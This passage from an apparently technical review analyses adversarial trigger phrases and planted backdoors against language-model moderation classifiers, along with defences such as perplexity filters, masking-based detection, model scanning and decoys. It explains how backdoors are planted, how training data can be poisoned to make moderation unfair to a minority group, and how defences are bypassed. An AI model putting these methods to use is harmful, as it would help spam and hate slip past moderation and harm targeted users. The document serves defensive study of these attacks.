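Xu and Wang also tried five-token phrases on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model that outsiders can reach only through an interface. They could not fine-tune it in the same way, so they inserted the phrases into the text and asked for a label. On fake news, GPT-3.5 labelled only 54.9% of the unmodified articles correctly, when random guessing between the two classes would score 50%. The phrases changed 64.2% of the correct answers, a larger share than on BERT, but with accuracy so close to chance this may not show stronger transfer.

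A classifier that is mostly guessing will change many of its answers whatever the attacker inserts. Suppose the model knows the answer to some posts and tosses a coin for the rest. Every wrong answer is then an unlucky guess, and there are about as many lucky ones. If the clean accuracy is $a$, the unlucky guesses make up $1-a$ of all posts, and so do the lucky ones. Now suppose that any change to the text makes the model toss the coin again. Half of the lucky guesses become wrong, so the share of correct answers that change is

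$$\frac{1-a}{2a}$$

For fake news, this gives 0.451 / (2 × 0.549) ≈ 41% for a phrase with no adversarial effect. The table compares this figure with the measured rate for each two-class task.

| Task | Clean accuracy | Measured success rate | Rate from fresh guessing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 54.9% | 64.2% | 41% |
| Fake reviews | 58.0% | 39.9% | 36% |
| Hate speech | 68.6% | 39.9% | 23% |
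| Film reviews, long | 86.8% | 51.0% | 8% |
| Film reviews, short | 92.5% | 23.8% | 4% |

Guessing could explain almost all of the rate on fake reviews and much of it on the other two moderation tasks. The film reviews are much better evidence that trigger phrases from RoBERTa affect GPT-3.5, because GPT-3.5 classified them accurately before the attack.

The last column is only a rough guide. A model that repeats its guess when the text changes slightly would score lower, and one that favours a single label could score higher. For instance, if half the articles were real, a model that called nearly every article real would be about 50% accurate. A phrase that made it call every article fake would change almost all of its correct answers but leave its accuracy at about 50%.

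The success rate also leaves out wrong answers that the phrase corrects. If the fake-news phrases changed wrong answers at the same rate as correct ones, accuracy would fall only from 54.9% to 48.6%. Accuracy after the attack would show whether the phrases made GPT-3.5 worse or just less consistent, but Xu and Wang do not report it.

Part of the low accuracy may come from the test itself. GPT-3.5 was scored by the same five-token rule as Llama 2, so a polite preamble before the label would count as an error. The fake-news labels may also be unreliable. The example article in the published Llama 2 prompt is an obvious spoof about a football manager whose new job is to hold a player's coat, yet it is labelled "real". A fine-tuned classifier can learn to reproduce mistaken labels, but GPT-3.5 had no such training and would be marked wrong for answering sensibly.

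The most useful control would be to insert five random words at the same place in the same posts. If the searched phrases changed far more answers than the random words did, that would be evidence of transfer. A tester should also submit each unmodified post several times, keep only those that the model labels correctly every time, and separately count answers that contain no label. Some recent benchmarks include similar controls. *JevAdvBench* (2026) gives the error rate when a model is given the same clean input again, and Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, compare their attacks with repeated inputs and harmless paraphrases.

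### Suffixes on small generative models

In *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025) searched for universal triggers on Qwen2-1.5B and tested them on Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama. They placed each trigger between the text and the words "The answer is:". All three are small generative models, with between one and two billion weights. None of the five tasks was moderation, but one was classifying film reviews by sentiment.

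With no labelled examples in the prompt, a four-token trigger cut Phi-1.5's accuracy on film reviews from about 71% to 42%. TinyLlama's accuracy fell by only two points on the same task, but its clean accuracy was already low, at 45%, which left little room for a drop. When Soor and colleagues added four labelled examples to the prompt, TinyLlama's clean accuracy rose to 86%, and the trigger cut it by seven points.

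Triggers of four, six and ten tokens each lowered Phi-1.5's accuracy by exactly 28.9 points on film reviews and by exactly 45.3 points on a task of judging whether two sentences have the same meaning. Different triggers would be unlikely to cause identical losses unless they made the model give the same answer to nearly every text. On a hate-speech task, this would help an attacker only if that answer were "harmless".

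*Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models* (2025) reports transfer tests in both directions between each pair of the same three models, using triggers found by a different search. Triggers found on Phi-1.5 raised TinyLlama's accuracy on yes-or-no questions by 10 to 15 points. TinyLlama had scored 52% without them, which is close to guessing, so the triggers may have pushed it towards the more common answer.

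Labelled examples in the prompt weaken the attack in some transfers, but they are not a reliable defence. Soor and colleagues write that such examples weaken the attack, and adding four did eliminate the 45-point loss on Phi-1.5. On Qwen2 itself, however, the four-token trigger reduced accuracy more with examples than without on all five tasks. The four-example results for Qwen2 also list identical accuracy losses for film reviews and yes-or-no questions at all three trigger lengths, which may be a copying error.

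### Evidence on current models

For chat models, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found that triggers transferred inconsistently among 13 open models.

The closest recent evidence on moderation comes from edits tailored to a single input, rather than reusable phrases. Lan and colleagues made these edits against Jev, a commercial model that answers a developer's question about a text with a probability for each option, and tried them on five similar models. Their tasks included filtering spam and unsafe content. Across all tasks, the edits changed between 39% and 52% of correct answers, but only 13% to 23% when they required two other language models to confirm that the correct label had stayed the same. No one has checked the phrases from RoBERTa this way, though page labels such as "Videos Loading Replay" are less likely than rewritten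 sentences to change what a post means.

An attacker who doesn't know a detector's underlying model but can query the detector can also train an imitation on its answers and attack the imitation. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated an earlier study of hate-speech detectors that included both this kind of imitation and edits made for a single input. They broadly confirmed its findings, though they think it slightly overstated the weaknesses. An imitation attack requires many answers from the detector, whereas Xu and colleagues found their phrases without any.

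### Many classifiers from one model, or one model for many tasks

*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, October 2026) reported that one suffix per dataset changed 43% of Jev's confident, correct answers on unseen documents. One of these suffixes changed 90% to 100% of answers on five other tasks, but the average over 72 pairs of tasks was 18%. Common fixed injections changed none. However, Lan and colleagues changed 46% of Jev's correct answers by adding simple fixed instructions to the text, counting an answer as changed if any of four instructions worked. They used different tasks and did not limit the test to confident answers, which may explain part of the gap.

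The phrases that Xu and colleagues found also work across tasks, but for a different reason. Many developers can download RoBERTa, and each then fine-tunes a separate copy. A phrase found on the public model has to keep working after that fine-tuning, and the developer can weaken its effect with a better template or more labelled posts. Customers of a model like Jev all use the same weights and change only the question, so a phrase found on one customer's task is processed by the same model on another's.

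A spammer attacking classifiers built on RoBERTa can search for trigger phrases on a downloaded copy of the model, without contacting any platform. If the classifiers use a shared commercial model, the spammer needs to see that model's answers on some task, but can do so as a customer, without querying the target platform.

If the vendor of a shared model retrains it to resist a trigger phrase, every customer benefits. Developers who have already built classifiers on downloaded copies of RoBERTa each have to test and repair their own. Customers of a shared model still need to test it on their own task, but they should include phrases found on other tasks, because a phrase that works against a news filter may also work against a hate-speech filter.

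## Experiments with backdoor triggers planted in the model or its training data

"Videos Loading Replay" exploits an unintended weakness in RoBERTa. An attacker who can tamper with a model or its training data before the moderation team uses it can create a weakness instead of searching for one. This takes more access than writing a post, but not always much more. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing them. Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) report in *LMSanitator* that the site had over 60,000 models. They imagine an attacker who uploads a doctored model, advertises it as good for spam detection and waits for an email provider to use it.

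### A backdoor for unknown tasks

An attacker who publishes a general-purpose model doesn't know what labels its users will need, so they can't train a trigger to produce the answer "harmless". Xu and colleagues instead tied each trigger to a fixed representation of the masked word, which is the list of 1,024 numbers from which RoBERTa-large predicts that word. The list normally depends on the post, but in the doctored model a trigger makes it almost the same for every post.

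To achieve this, Xu and colleagues added a second loss to RoBERTa's usual training on hidden words:

$$L_B = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|D'|} \sum_{(x', y) \in D'} \lVert F_B(x', t_i) - v_i \rVert_2$$

Here $K$ is the number of triggers, $t_i$ is a trigger and $v_i$ is the list that the attacker chose for it. The list $F_B(x', t_i)$ is what the model computes for the masked word in passage $x'$ when the passage contains $t_i$. The loss is zero if every trigger always produces exactly its chosen list. The attacker also keeps the usual loss so that the model still works normally on other text. One pass through 30,000 Wikipedia sentences was enough to plant the backdoors. Wei and colleagues planted similar backdoors in RoBERTa-large in under 70 minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

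When a moderation team later fine-tunes the model, the model learns which representations go with "hate" and which with "harmless". The planted representation has to get one of these two labels, so the trigger produces that label, but the attacker can't choose which one.

Xu and colleagues planted six triggers, each a single rare token, to cover both labels. The list of numbers chosen for each trigger repeats a pattern of two 1s and two −1s. There are six such patterns, and they form three pairs of opposites, such as (1, 1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1, 1). If the classifier chose between two labels by the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers, opposite lists would get opposite labels, so each pair would supply one trigger for each label. RoBERTa's last layers are more complicated, so this only roughly explains why the design works.

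The results, in per cent, are averages over the four templates:

| Measure | Fake reviews | Fake news | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, untampered model | 85.9 | 76.8 | 81.8 |
| Clean accuracy, backdoored model | 83.8 | 75.2 | 79.3 |
| Attack success rate, backdoored model | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.6 |

The backdoor lowered clean accuracy by about two points. Accuracy varied by more than that between templates, so the drop would give a team no reason to suspect a backdoor.

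As with adversarial triggers, an attack counts as successful if any trigger in the set changes the label, in either direction. A spammer only needs a trigger that makes the classifier output "harmless", and could find one by posting a few test messages. Because the planted representation hardly depends on the post, a trigger that works on a few posts should work on nearly all posts.

The same scoring rule may make one defence look worse than it is. A perplexity filter, which deletes words that a language model rates as unlikely in context, left the attack's success rate on hate speech at 87.9%. If three of the six triggers point to the wrong label for a given post, and the filter catches each of them half the time, at least one gets through in 1 − 0.5³ ≈ 88% of cases. The filter might therefore stop half of the attempts by spammers who get only one try each.

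### Why more labelled posts do not remove it

Xu and colleagues trained classifiers for hate speech, film reviews and news topics on the backdoored model, using 8 to 128 examples per class. The backdoor triggers' success rate stayed between 96% and 100% across this range, whereas extra data weakened adversarial triggers.

A more confident classifier is harder for an adversarial trigger to sway, but a planted trigger overwrites the prediction however confident the classifier would have been. When a hateful post contains the planted trigger, the classifier works from the same list of numbers as it would for a friendly post containing it. The labelled posts don't contain the trigger, so fine-tuning never penalises the model for responding to it. More examples may only fix more firmly which label the classifier gives that list. Xu and colleagues' plots fit this account, because the backdoor trigger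 moved the representation of the masked word into a clearly separate group, further than an adversarial trigger did.

Much larger training sets may weaken these backdoors. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which such backdoors lost much of their effect once the training set exceeded 32,000 examples, because the model gradually forgot them. That threshold is 125 times the largest set that Xu and colleagues used for a two-class task. The forgetting also depends on changing the model's weights. In prompt-tuning, developers freeze the model and train only a small set of extra numbers fed in with each post. Wei and colleagues found that backdoors persisted under prompt-tuning as the training set grew.

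Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack*, report that Xu and colleagues' backdoor still succeeded 98% to 99% of the time on BERT models trained on the whole of OLID, a set of tweets labelled as offensive or not. But the paper's example of this backdoor, "Videos Loading Replay", is an adversarial trigger, which involves no tampering with the model or its training data, so it is unclear whether the paper reproduced the right attack.

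### Templates as triggers

In Zhao and colleagues' own attack, ProAttack, the attacker tampers with the labelled posts instead of the public model. The attacker gives some posts from one class a different template from the rest, but adds no odd words and leaves the labels correct. The model learns to associate that template with the class and later assigns the class to posts that use it.

In the few-shot tests on OLID, with 24 examples per class, the attack succeeded on 91% to 97% of tweets, depending on the pre-trained model. The table shows how the result for BERT-large depended on the number of poisoned examples:

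| Poisoned examples | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.7% | 72.4% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 68.1% |
| 6 | 77.8% | 67.4% |
| 8 | 85.4% | 67.6% |
| 10 | 96.7% | 65.0% |

The ten poisoned examples make up a fifth of the training set. Clean accuracy was 69.0% without poisoning, and the strongest version of the attack reduced it by four points. With the full training set, poisoning did not reduce accuracy. Some of the attack's success at the top of the table may also be ordinary error, since a classifier that gets three tweets in ten wrong will misclassify many tweets with any template.

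A spammer acting alone would struggle to use ProAttack, because the platform, not the spammer, adds the template to the post. The attack makes more sense for a contractor or employee who can change both the training data and the template. A spammer could type the trigger template's words into a post, but the classifier would then receive two templates, which is a different test from the ProAttack experiments.

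Filters that look for strange words do little to stop this attack. On OLID, with full training sets, a perplexity filter left the attack's success rate at 97% or higher. A defence that rewrites each tweet in a fixed grammatical form left it at about 99% and cut clean accuracy by ten points. In the few-shot setting, though, a team could read its 48 training examples and notice that one template appears with only one label.

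### Poisoning that makes moderation unfair

In *FABLE*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker, such as a competitor's spy, who wants a platform to treat a group of users unfairly. The attacker takes harmless training posts linked to a minority group, inserts a trigger word and relabels the posts as abusive. The detector then learns to associate the group with abuse.

One of their measures of unfairness is the gap between the shares of posts that the detector flags in each group:

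$$\Delta_{DP} = \left| P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{minority}) - P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{majority}) \right|$$

If a detector flags 12% of posts linked to Black people and 10% of posts linked to white people, the gap is two percentage points. Liang and colleagues also compare the groups using only posts that are actually abusive. The table gives accuracy and the gap across all posts for three detectors, tested on 16,672 online comments, of which 27.4% were toxic.

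| Detector | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 73.6% | 65.2% | 1.5 points | 2.0 points |
| HateBERT | 75.9% | 66.0% | 1.7 points | 2.5 points |
| BERT with debiasing | 72.7% | 64.9% | 1.1 points | 10.3 points |

The attack widened the gap by less than a point for the two ordinary detectors but by about nine points for the one trained with a method for reducing bias. A team that has tried to make its detector fair should therefore still check the gap after every retraining.

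All three detectors were weak before the attack. A program that never flagged anything would have scored 72.6%. The attack also cut accuracy by 8 to 10 points, which a team would probably notice if it tested the detector on trustworthy data. The trigger word's contribution is unclear, since mislabelling the group's posts could cause much of the damage. A control that changed the same labels without inserting any words would isolate the trigger word's effect.

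Liang and colleagues count the debiased detector as a kind of defence, but they tested no method of finding the poisoned posts. They argue that the attack is hard to detect, partly because having people review the data is expensive. That is a fair point about thousands of comments, but one person can read a few-shot set of 128 posts in an afternoon and would notice harmless ones marked as abusive.

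### Recent attacks on larger moderation models

Larger models and training sets don't prevent this kind of tampering. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, fine-tuned Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier, on 6,000 examples and found that poisoning 1% of them could make it miss up to 96% of harmful prompts containing a trigger. Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanMaxxing*, planted backdoors in three open image-moderation models, with success rates of 93% to 100% and almost no loss of accuracy on images without the trigger. However, an AI agent that inspected the models' weights flagged every tampered model and no clean ones. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned language models, includes a classifier that labels harmful messages safe when a trigger is present.

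### Masking-differential prompting

Many defences against backdoors need more clean data than a few-shot team has. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* introduces masking-differential prompting, a defence that works with 16 examples per class. It relies on a backdoored classifier's heavy dependence on the trigger. Hiding the trigger should change the classifier's prediction much more than hiding a few words of an ordinary post.

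The defender first runs each labelled example through the model and stores the probability that the model gives to every word in its vocabulary for filling the blank. These stored predictions serve as reference points, or anchors. When a new post arrives, the defender measures how far its prediction $k$ is from each anchor $a_i$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(k \,\|\, a_i) = \sum_{v} k_v \log \frac{k_v}{a_{i,v}}$$

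Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and the divergence is zero if the two predictions are identical. With 32 labelled examples, the post gets 32 distances, which together give its position relative to the anchors.

The defender then masks a random fifth of the post's words, measures the distances again and ranks the anchors from nearest to furthest. The rank correlation between the original and new orders is 1 if the order is unchanged and −1 if it has reversed. The defender repeats this 50 times with different words masked and flags the post if the correlation varies by more than a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the defence wrongly flagged about 5% of the clean training examples.

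Suppose a hateful post contains a one-word trigger, and masking the trigger reverses the order of the anchors. The trigger is masked in about 10 of the 50 trials, so the correlation is −1 in those and 1 in the other 40, which gives a standard deviation of 0.8. For a clean post, if the order of the anchors never changes, the standard deviation is zero.

The defence missed 1.8% of rare-word triggers on short film reviews when it used the whole vocabulary, but 24.9% when the researchers measured only how much the probability of the predicted class varied. They also trained the template so that masking changes predictions on clean posts less, which helps to distinguish these posts from ones containing triggers. The main drawback is computing time, since the model has to process every post about 50 extra times.

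### The trade-off between strength and stealth

A theorem in the same study shows why an attacker would find it hard to avoid detection. It covers a simplified case with two labels, a single anchor and a post of $n$ words, one of which is the trigger. The defender masks one word at a time. While the trigger is visible, the model gives the attacker's label a probability of at least $\kappa^+$, which is above one half. When the defender masks the trigger, the probability falls to $\kappa^-$ or less, which is below one half. To stay under the detection threshold $\gamma$, the attacker needs

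$$\left| h(\kappa^+) - h(\kappa^-) \right| \le \frac{n}{\sqrt{n-1}} \, \gamma$$

where $h(p)$ is the divergence from the anchor when the model gives the attacker's label a probability of $p$. If the anchor's own probability is $p^*$, then

$$h(p) = p \log \frac{p}{p^*} + (1 - p) \log \frac{1 - p}{1 - p^*}$$

The bound follows from the formula for a standard deviation. Masking each word in turn gives $n$ measurements. In the best case for the attacker, $n-1$ of them are equal and only the one with the trigger masked differs. The standard deviation is then the size of that difference multiplied by $\sqrt{n-1}/n$.

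For a ten-word post, this multiplier is 0.3. If the anchor has $p^* = 0.1$, a strong trigger that raises the probability of "harmless" from 0.2 to 0.9 changes $h$ from 0.04 to 1.76, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.51. A weak trigger that raises the probability only to 0.6 gives a standard deviation of about 0.21. With a threshold of 0.3, the defence catches the strong trigger and misses the weak one. But the weak trigger only just flips the label, and may fail on posts that are more obviously hateful. If the model is accurate enough on clean posts and its output changes little under masking, the threshold can be set low enough to catch every effective trigger.

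The theorem gives less protection to long posts. In a 100-word post, the multiplier falls to about 0.1, and the strong trigger's standard deviation drops to 0.17. The working version of the defence avoids much of this problem by masking a fifth of the words at a time, so it hides a one-word trigger equally often in posts of any length. But its test datasets averaged between 10 and 24 words per text, so its performance on news articles is unknown. The theorem also assumes that the trigger appears only once. Tests should include posts that repeat the trigger, because masking one copy would leave the others visible.

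### Results on film reviews and other short texts

The researchers gave the attacker a full training set for each task and the defender only 16 examples per class. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each defence missed on short film reviews. In a learned template, trained numbers replace words.

| Kind of backdoor | Perplexity filter | Masking, learned template | Masking, ordinary-word template |
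|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 9.3 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Inserted sentence | 26.7 | 3.5 | 19.0 |
| Altered embedding of one word | 12.9 | 0.7 | 10.1 |
| Word combinations, early layers only | 7.4 | 4.8 | 18.4 |

With learned templates, the masking defence worked much better than the perplexity filter, especially against inserted sentences, which contain no strange words to catch. Two other defences, designed for larger training sets, missed between 38% and 89% of attacks on the same reviews. The perplexity filter missed fewer attacks than the masking defence in three of the 25 tests, although the researchers claim that masking missed the fewest in every test. In one of the three, on sentences to be classified as subjective or objective, the filter missed 4.1% of attacks and the masking defence missed 10.3%.

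The masking defence's advantage over the filter shrinks or disappears when templates use ordinary words. On a second set of film reviews, the masking defence missed more attacks than the filter for three of the five kinds of backdoor, though the filter's figures come from models with learned templates. This matters because Xu and colleagues' classifiers used templates made of ordinary words or just a masked word.

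None of the five datasets involved moderation. The researchers left Xu and colleagues' backdoor for later work, saying that its attacker knows the exact template, but Xu and colleagues assume an attacker with no knowledge of the task. The defence looks well suited to this backdoor, because the planted representation should disappear when the trigger does, but this would need testing.

### Checking the model before using it

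A team can also examine a downloaded model before it labels any posts. Wei and colleagues designed LMSanitator to detect backdoors that tie a trigger to a fixed representation, including the type that Xu and colleagues planted. The trigger word is difficult to guess directly, so LMSanitator inserts artificial word embeddings into clean sentences and adjusts the embeddings until the model produces an abnormal output. If the search finds such outputs, the team can discard the model, or it can keep the model frozen, watch for similar outputs during use and remove the trigger from the posts that produce them.

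LMSanitator correctly classified 92.8% of 960 models, half of them backdoored. It also found 11 of the 12 backdoors in two models that other researchers had published on Hugging Face to demonstrate an attack. Backdoors are presumably much rarer in practice than in the 960-model test. If one public model in a thousand were backdoored and the tool wrongly flagged 5% of clean models, it would flag about 50 clean models for every backdoored one. A team that can easily download another model could tolerate that many false alarms.

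### Checking explanations

Classifiers built on generative models can explain their answers, which gives a defender something else to check. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, planted backdoors in two models with seven billion weights and asked each for a label and a short reason. Their score is

$$D(x) = 1 - \max(G_{\text{words}}, G_{\text{clause}})$$

where $G_{\text{words}}$ is the share of content words in the reason that also occur in the post, and $G_{\text{clause}}$ is the reason's similarity to the closest clause in the post. If three of the five content words in a reason come from the post, and no clause is a closer match, the score is 0.4. A high score means that the reason has little to do with the post. The defender sets the threshold using 256 clean examples.

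On toxic comments, fewer than 2% of posts with a trigger both received the attacker's label and passed the check, which wrongly flagged no more than 3.7% of clean posts. A perplexity filter let through at least 80% in several of the same tests. The backdoors had changed the models' labels without training them to generate a matching reason.

An attacker who expects the check can also teach the model to give convincing reasons. Liu and Zou tried this on news topics and found that 69% to 92% of attacks passed, even when they allowed the check to flag 10% of clean articles. Extra tests, such as asking the model to classify only the passages it had quoted as evidence, reduced this to 46% to 63%. These tests still rely on answers from the backdoored model, and Liu and Zou recommend using them to choose posts for human review rather than to block them automatically.

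## Trials of defences against adversarial triggers

The perplexity filter that let most backdoor triggers through works much better against "Videos Loading Replay". When Xu and colleagues put this filter in front of their hate-speech classifiers, the success rate of the set of triggers containing that phrase fell from 35.5% to 11.5%, but accuracy on ordinary posts also fell by five points. Other defences have similar drawbacks, and only some of the trials included an attacker who knew about the defence.

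### Deleting unlikely words

The filter removes each word of a post in turn and uses GPT-2-large to measure the perplexity of the remaining text. If perplexity falls, the filter deletes the word permanently. Suppose an eight-word post has an average loss of 4 per word, which is a perplexity of about 55. An inserted word with a loss of 10 raises the average to 4.7 and the perplexity to about 106. Removing that word brings perplexity back to about 55, so the filter deletes it.

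Ordinary words are at risk of removal for the same reason. If deleting a word didn't change the other words' probabilities, perplexity would fall whenever the deleted word was harder to predict than the post's average. Nearly every post has such words, but deleting one often makes its neighbours harder to predict, which prevents many ordinary words from being removed.

Xu and Wang tested a similar filter that deletes a word only if removing it changes perplexity by more than a threshold, whose value they do not give. The table compares the two filters on hate speech.

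| Filter and trigger phrases | Success before filtering | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold: all-purpose, three tokens | 35.5% | 11.5% |
| No threshold: position-sensitive, five tokens | 51.1% | 17.9% |
| Threshold: older search, five tokens | 57.2% | 45.6% |
| Threshold: stronger LinkPrompt phrases, five tokens | 73.0% | 45.1% |
| Threshold: weaker LinkPrompt phrases, five tokens | 37.8% | 51.5% |

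The filter with a threshold lowered accuracy by about 16 points on hate speech and 10 on short film reviews, compared with 5 and 2.5 for the filter without one. A threshold above zero should do less harm, not more, because the filter would delete fewer words. Perhaps the threshold was negative, so the filter also deleted words whose removal slightly raised perplexity.

The damage to ordinary posts may also explain why the weaker phrases succeeded more often after filtering. The hate-speech classifiers of Xu and colleagues were 81.8% accurate. If Xu and Wang's were similar, a 16-point loss means that the filter made about a fifth of the correct answers wrong even without a trigger. After filtering, all three groups of five-token phrases had success rates between 45% and 52%, whatever their rates before, as one would expect if the filter itself caused many of the changes. Filtering the same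 posts without triggers and counting the changed labels would settle whether it did.

LinkPrompt phrases may also have a real advantage, because their words help to predict one another. If "Replay" is likely after "Loading", deleting "Loading" makes "Replay" less likely, and perplexity may not fall. A filter that tests one word at a time could then leave most of the phrase in place.

The attacker did not search for phrases that would pass the filter in either trial. An attacker with access to the classifier could try this. Arockiaraj and colleagues penalised phrases with high perplexity under GPT-2, and their triggers still fooled a classifier on nearly all positive film reviews.

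### The cost of false alarms

A five-point loss of accuracy means 50,000 more errors per million posts. If 1% of the posts are hateful, at most 10,000 of the extra errors can be missed hateful posts, so at least 40,000 must be harmless posts that the classifier now flags. This assumes that the filter lowers accuracy as much on the platform's mix of posts as it did on the test data.

The filter can still be worth using if attacks are common enough. On posts with a position-sensitive five-token trigger, it raised accuracy from about 40% to between 63% and 67%, depending on whether the success rate is calculated over posts that were classified correctly before or after filtering. With that improvement, about one post in six would have to contain a trigger for the filter to prevent more errors than it caused. A platform could reduce the errors the filter causes by keeping the original labels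 and using the filter only to select posts for human review, choosing those it changes from harmless to hateful.

The extra errors probably affect some writers more than others. GPT-2 assigns a word a low probability if similar uses were rare in its training text, as is the case for much slang, dialect and deliberate misspelling. Le (2022), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, collected altered spellings that people use in online comments, such as "demokRATs" and "dirrrty". A filter that deletes both words from "the demokRATs are dirrrty" removes both the target and the insult. It could also delete the words that show a post in dialect is friendly. Neither of the two filter studies gives error rates for different groups of writers, and a platform should measure these before it deletes anything automatically.

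### Decoys for the attacker's search

A defender can plant a weakness and watch for anyone who uses it, instead of looking for strange words in general. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) borrows this idea from honeypots in computer security, which are fake targets that attract intruders.

To protect the label "harmless", the defender picks a decoy word, say "marzipan". The defender adds it to copies of hateful training posts, labels the copies harmless, and trains the classifier on them together with the ordinary posts:

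$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} + \gamma \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{decoy}}$$

The weight $\gamma$ sets how much the decoy examples count in training. Training on these examples creates a backdoor that the defender controls. When an attacker runs a gradient-guided search for words that make the classifier label hateful posts as harmless, the search should find the decoy or a word close to it. A second network reads the output of the classifier's last layer and learns to recognise posts that contain the decoy. Checking only for the decoy word itself, "marzipan", would miss attacks that use a neighbouring word.

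Le and colleagues caught up to 99% of attacks by attackers who did not know about the decoys, and in most cases flagged less than 2% of ordinary texts. They then let the attacker avoid the most obvious triggers by skipping the 20 best candidate words at each step. Their defence for BERT still caught between 85% and 100% of these attacks on four tasks when it used five decoys per label, but it caught only 1.6% on one set of film reviews when it used a single decoy.

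A simpler detector is trained on phrases that the defender finds by running the trigger search several times on their own classifier. It caught an average of 89% of attacks across the same four BERT tests, compared with 92% for five decoys. A tool for spotting misspellings did little better than chance. In the BERT test on film reviews, it flagged 55% of attacked texts and 52% of ordinary ones.

When attacks are rare, small differences in the false-alarm rate greatly change the share of flagged posts that are attacks. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million contain a trigger. At the rates Le and colleagues measured for five decoys on film reviews, the detector would catch 853 of the 1,000 and wrongly flag about 40,000 ordinary posts, so roughly one flagged post in 48 would be an attack. At their rates for news topics, it would catch 940 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so nearly half of the flagged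 posts would be attacks.

Le and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the classifier contained decoys and built an imitation of the detector. These attackers almost always evaded detection when there was one decoy per label, but ten or more decoys caught over 98% of their attacks. Attackers with access to the real detector greatly reduced the detection rate, however many decoys there were.

Peng, He and colleagues (2024), in *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, exploited that last weakness much more effectively. When they attacked a BERT classifier of film reviews, the share of attacks the detector caught fell from 92% to 50%, and it also flagged 30.5% of ordinary texts. On an older type of network, the detector caught fewer than 10% of attacks on every task. They call the attack black-box, meaning that the attacker cannot see inside the system, but their search uses the detector's output. It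 is therefore closest to the case in which Le and colleagues had already seen their defence fail.

Le and colleagues suggest using 30 decoys per label against the most persistent attackers who lack the detector, but Peng and colleagues found that 50 decoys lowered one network's accuracy by about 35%.

Le and colleagues tested their defence on a fake news detector trained on over 4,000 articles. Adding a three-token phrase to the end of an article cut the detector's accuracy to 5% on real news and 16% on fake news. In a study of 78 readers, the phrase lowered the readability score of 500-word articles only from 7.4 to 7.0 out of 10. With three decoys, the defence detected up to 99% of the attacks.

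The decoys would probably not have caught "Videos Loading Replay". The search that found this phrase ran on the public model, so decoys in a platform's own copy could not have attracted it. The publisher of the public model could plant decoys before release, but each platform would then need a matching detector that still worked after fine-tuning.

### Training on attacked texts

Adversarial training adds attacked examples with their correct labels to the training set, so that the classifier learns to ignore the attack. Arockiaraj and colleagues ran 100 rounds of this, which took about two hours in total. In each round, they searched for triggers that made the classifier label negative film reviews as positive, added them to the training sentences and retrained the classifier.

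Accuracy on attacked negative reviews rose from 3.0% to 48.8%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews rose slightly, from 82.5% to 83.9%. That was the result when every training sentence carried a trigger. Mixing in the original sentences gave only 32.9% under attack and lowered ordinary accuracy to about 78%. (The summary of the study gives 12% as the starting point under attack, apparently from a separate test with more grammatical triggers.)

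This is a large gain against an attacker who could search again after each round, but the classifier still misclassified more than half of the attacked reviews. The gain may also depend on the trigger's position. The triggers always came first, so the classifier could have learned to give less weight to the opening words of a review. A phrase at the end might then work as well as before, but Arockiaraj and colleagues did not test that.

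Training against one kind of attack does not reliably protect against another. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied models that give texts a score, including rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. Their training penalises the model when an altered text $x'$ scores higher than the original $x$:

$$w \, \max\left(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\right)^2$$

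Here $s$ is the score and $w$ is the weight of the penalty. If a passage scores 0.2 and its altered version scores 0.5, the penalty is $0.09w$. If the altered version scores lower, there is no penalty.

The table shows how well rerankers trained in different ways resisted two attacks. In one, the attacker uses the gradient to keep swapping words in an irrelevant passage until it ranks first. In the other, the attacker inserts a random sentence into a relevant passage and succeeds if the passage's score rises.

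| Extra training | Average steps needed for word swaps | Success of inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 21.1% |
| Gradient-guided word swaps | 178 | 21.8% |
| Inserted text | 52 | 0.2% |
| Four methods combined | 151 | 0.3% |

Training rerankers on word swaps nearly tripled the number of steps an attacker needed but did nothing against inserted sentences. Training them on inserted text almost eliminated their vulnerability to inserted sentences but made them slightly more vulnerable to word swaps. Combining the two kinds of training worked against both attacks without making the rerankers less useful. For reward models, which score chatbots' answers, training on inserted text also made word swaps harder.

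A trigger phrase is an insertion whose words come from a gradient-guided search, so it partly resembles both attacks. Tamber and colleagues inserted random sentences rather than phrases found by search, and none of their models was a moderation classifier. Their results are still a good reason to train on inserted phrases and not rely on a standard set of synonym swaps.

Another form of adversarial training changes the numbers that represent each word instead of the words themselves. Peng and colleagues tested three versions against their own triggers. On a task of telling subjective from objective sentences, the training raised an older recurrent network's accuracy under attack from 8% to between 56% and 66%. Results for BERT were mixed, so a team using a pre-trained model can't assume that the training will help. BERT's accuracy under attack fell from 49% to between 43% and 44% on the same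 task. On news topics, it was 33% without the training and between 19% and 59% with it.

### Sixteen examples per class

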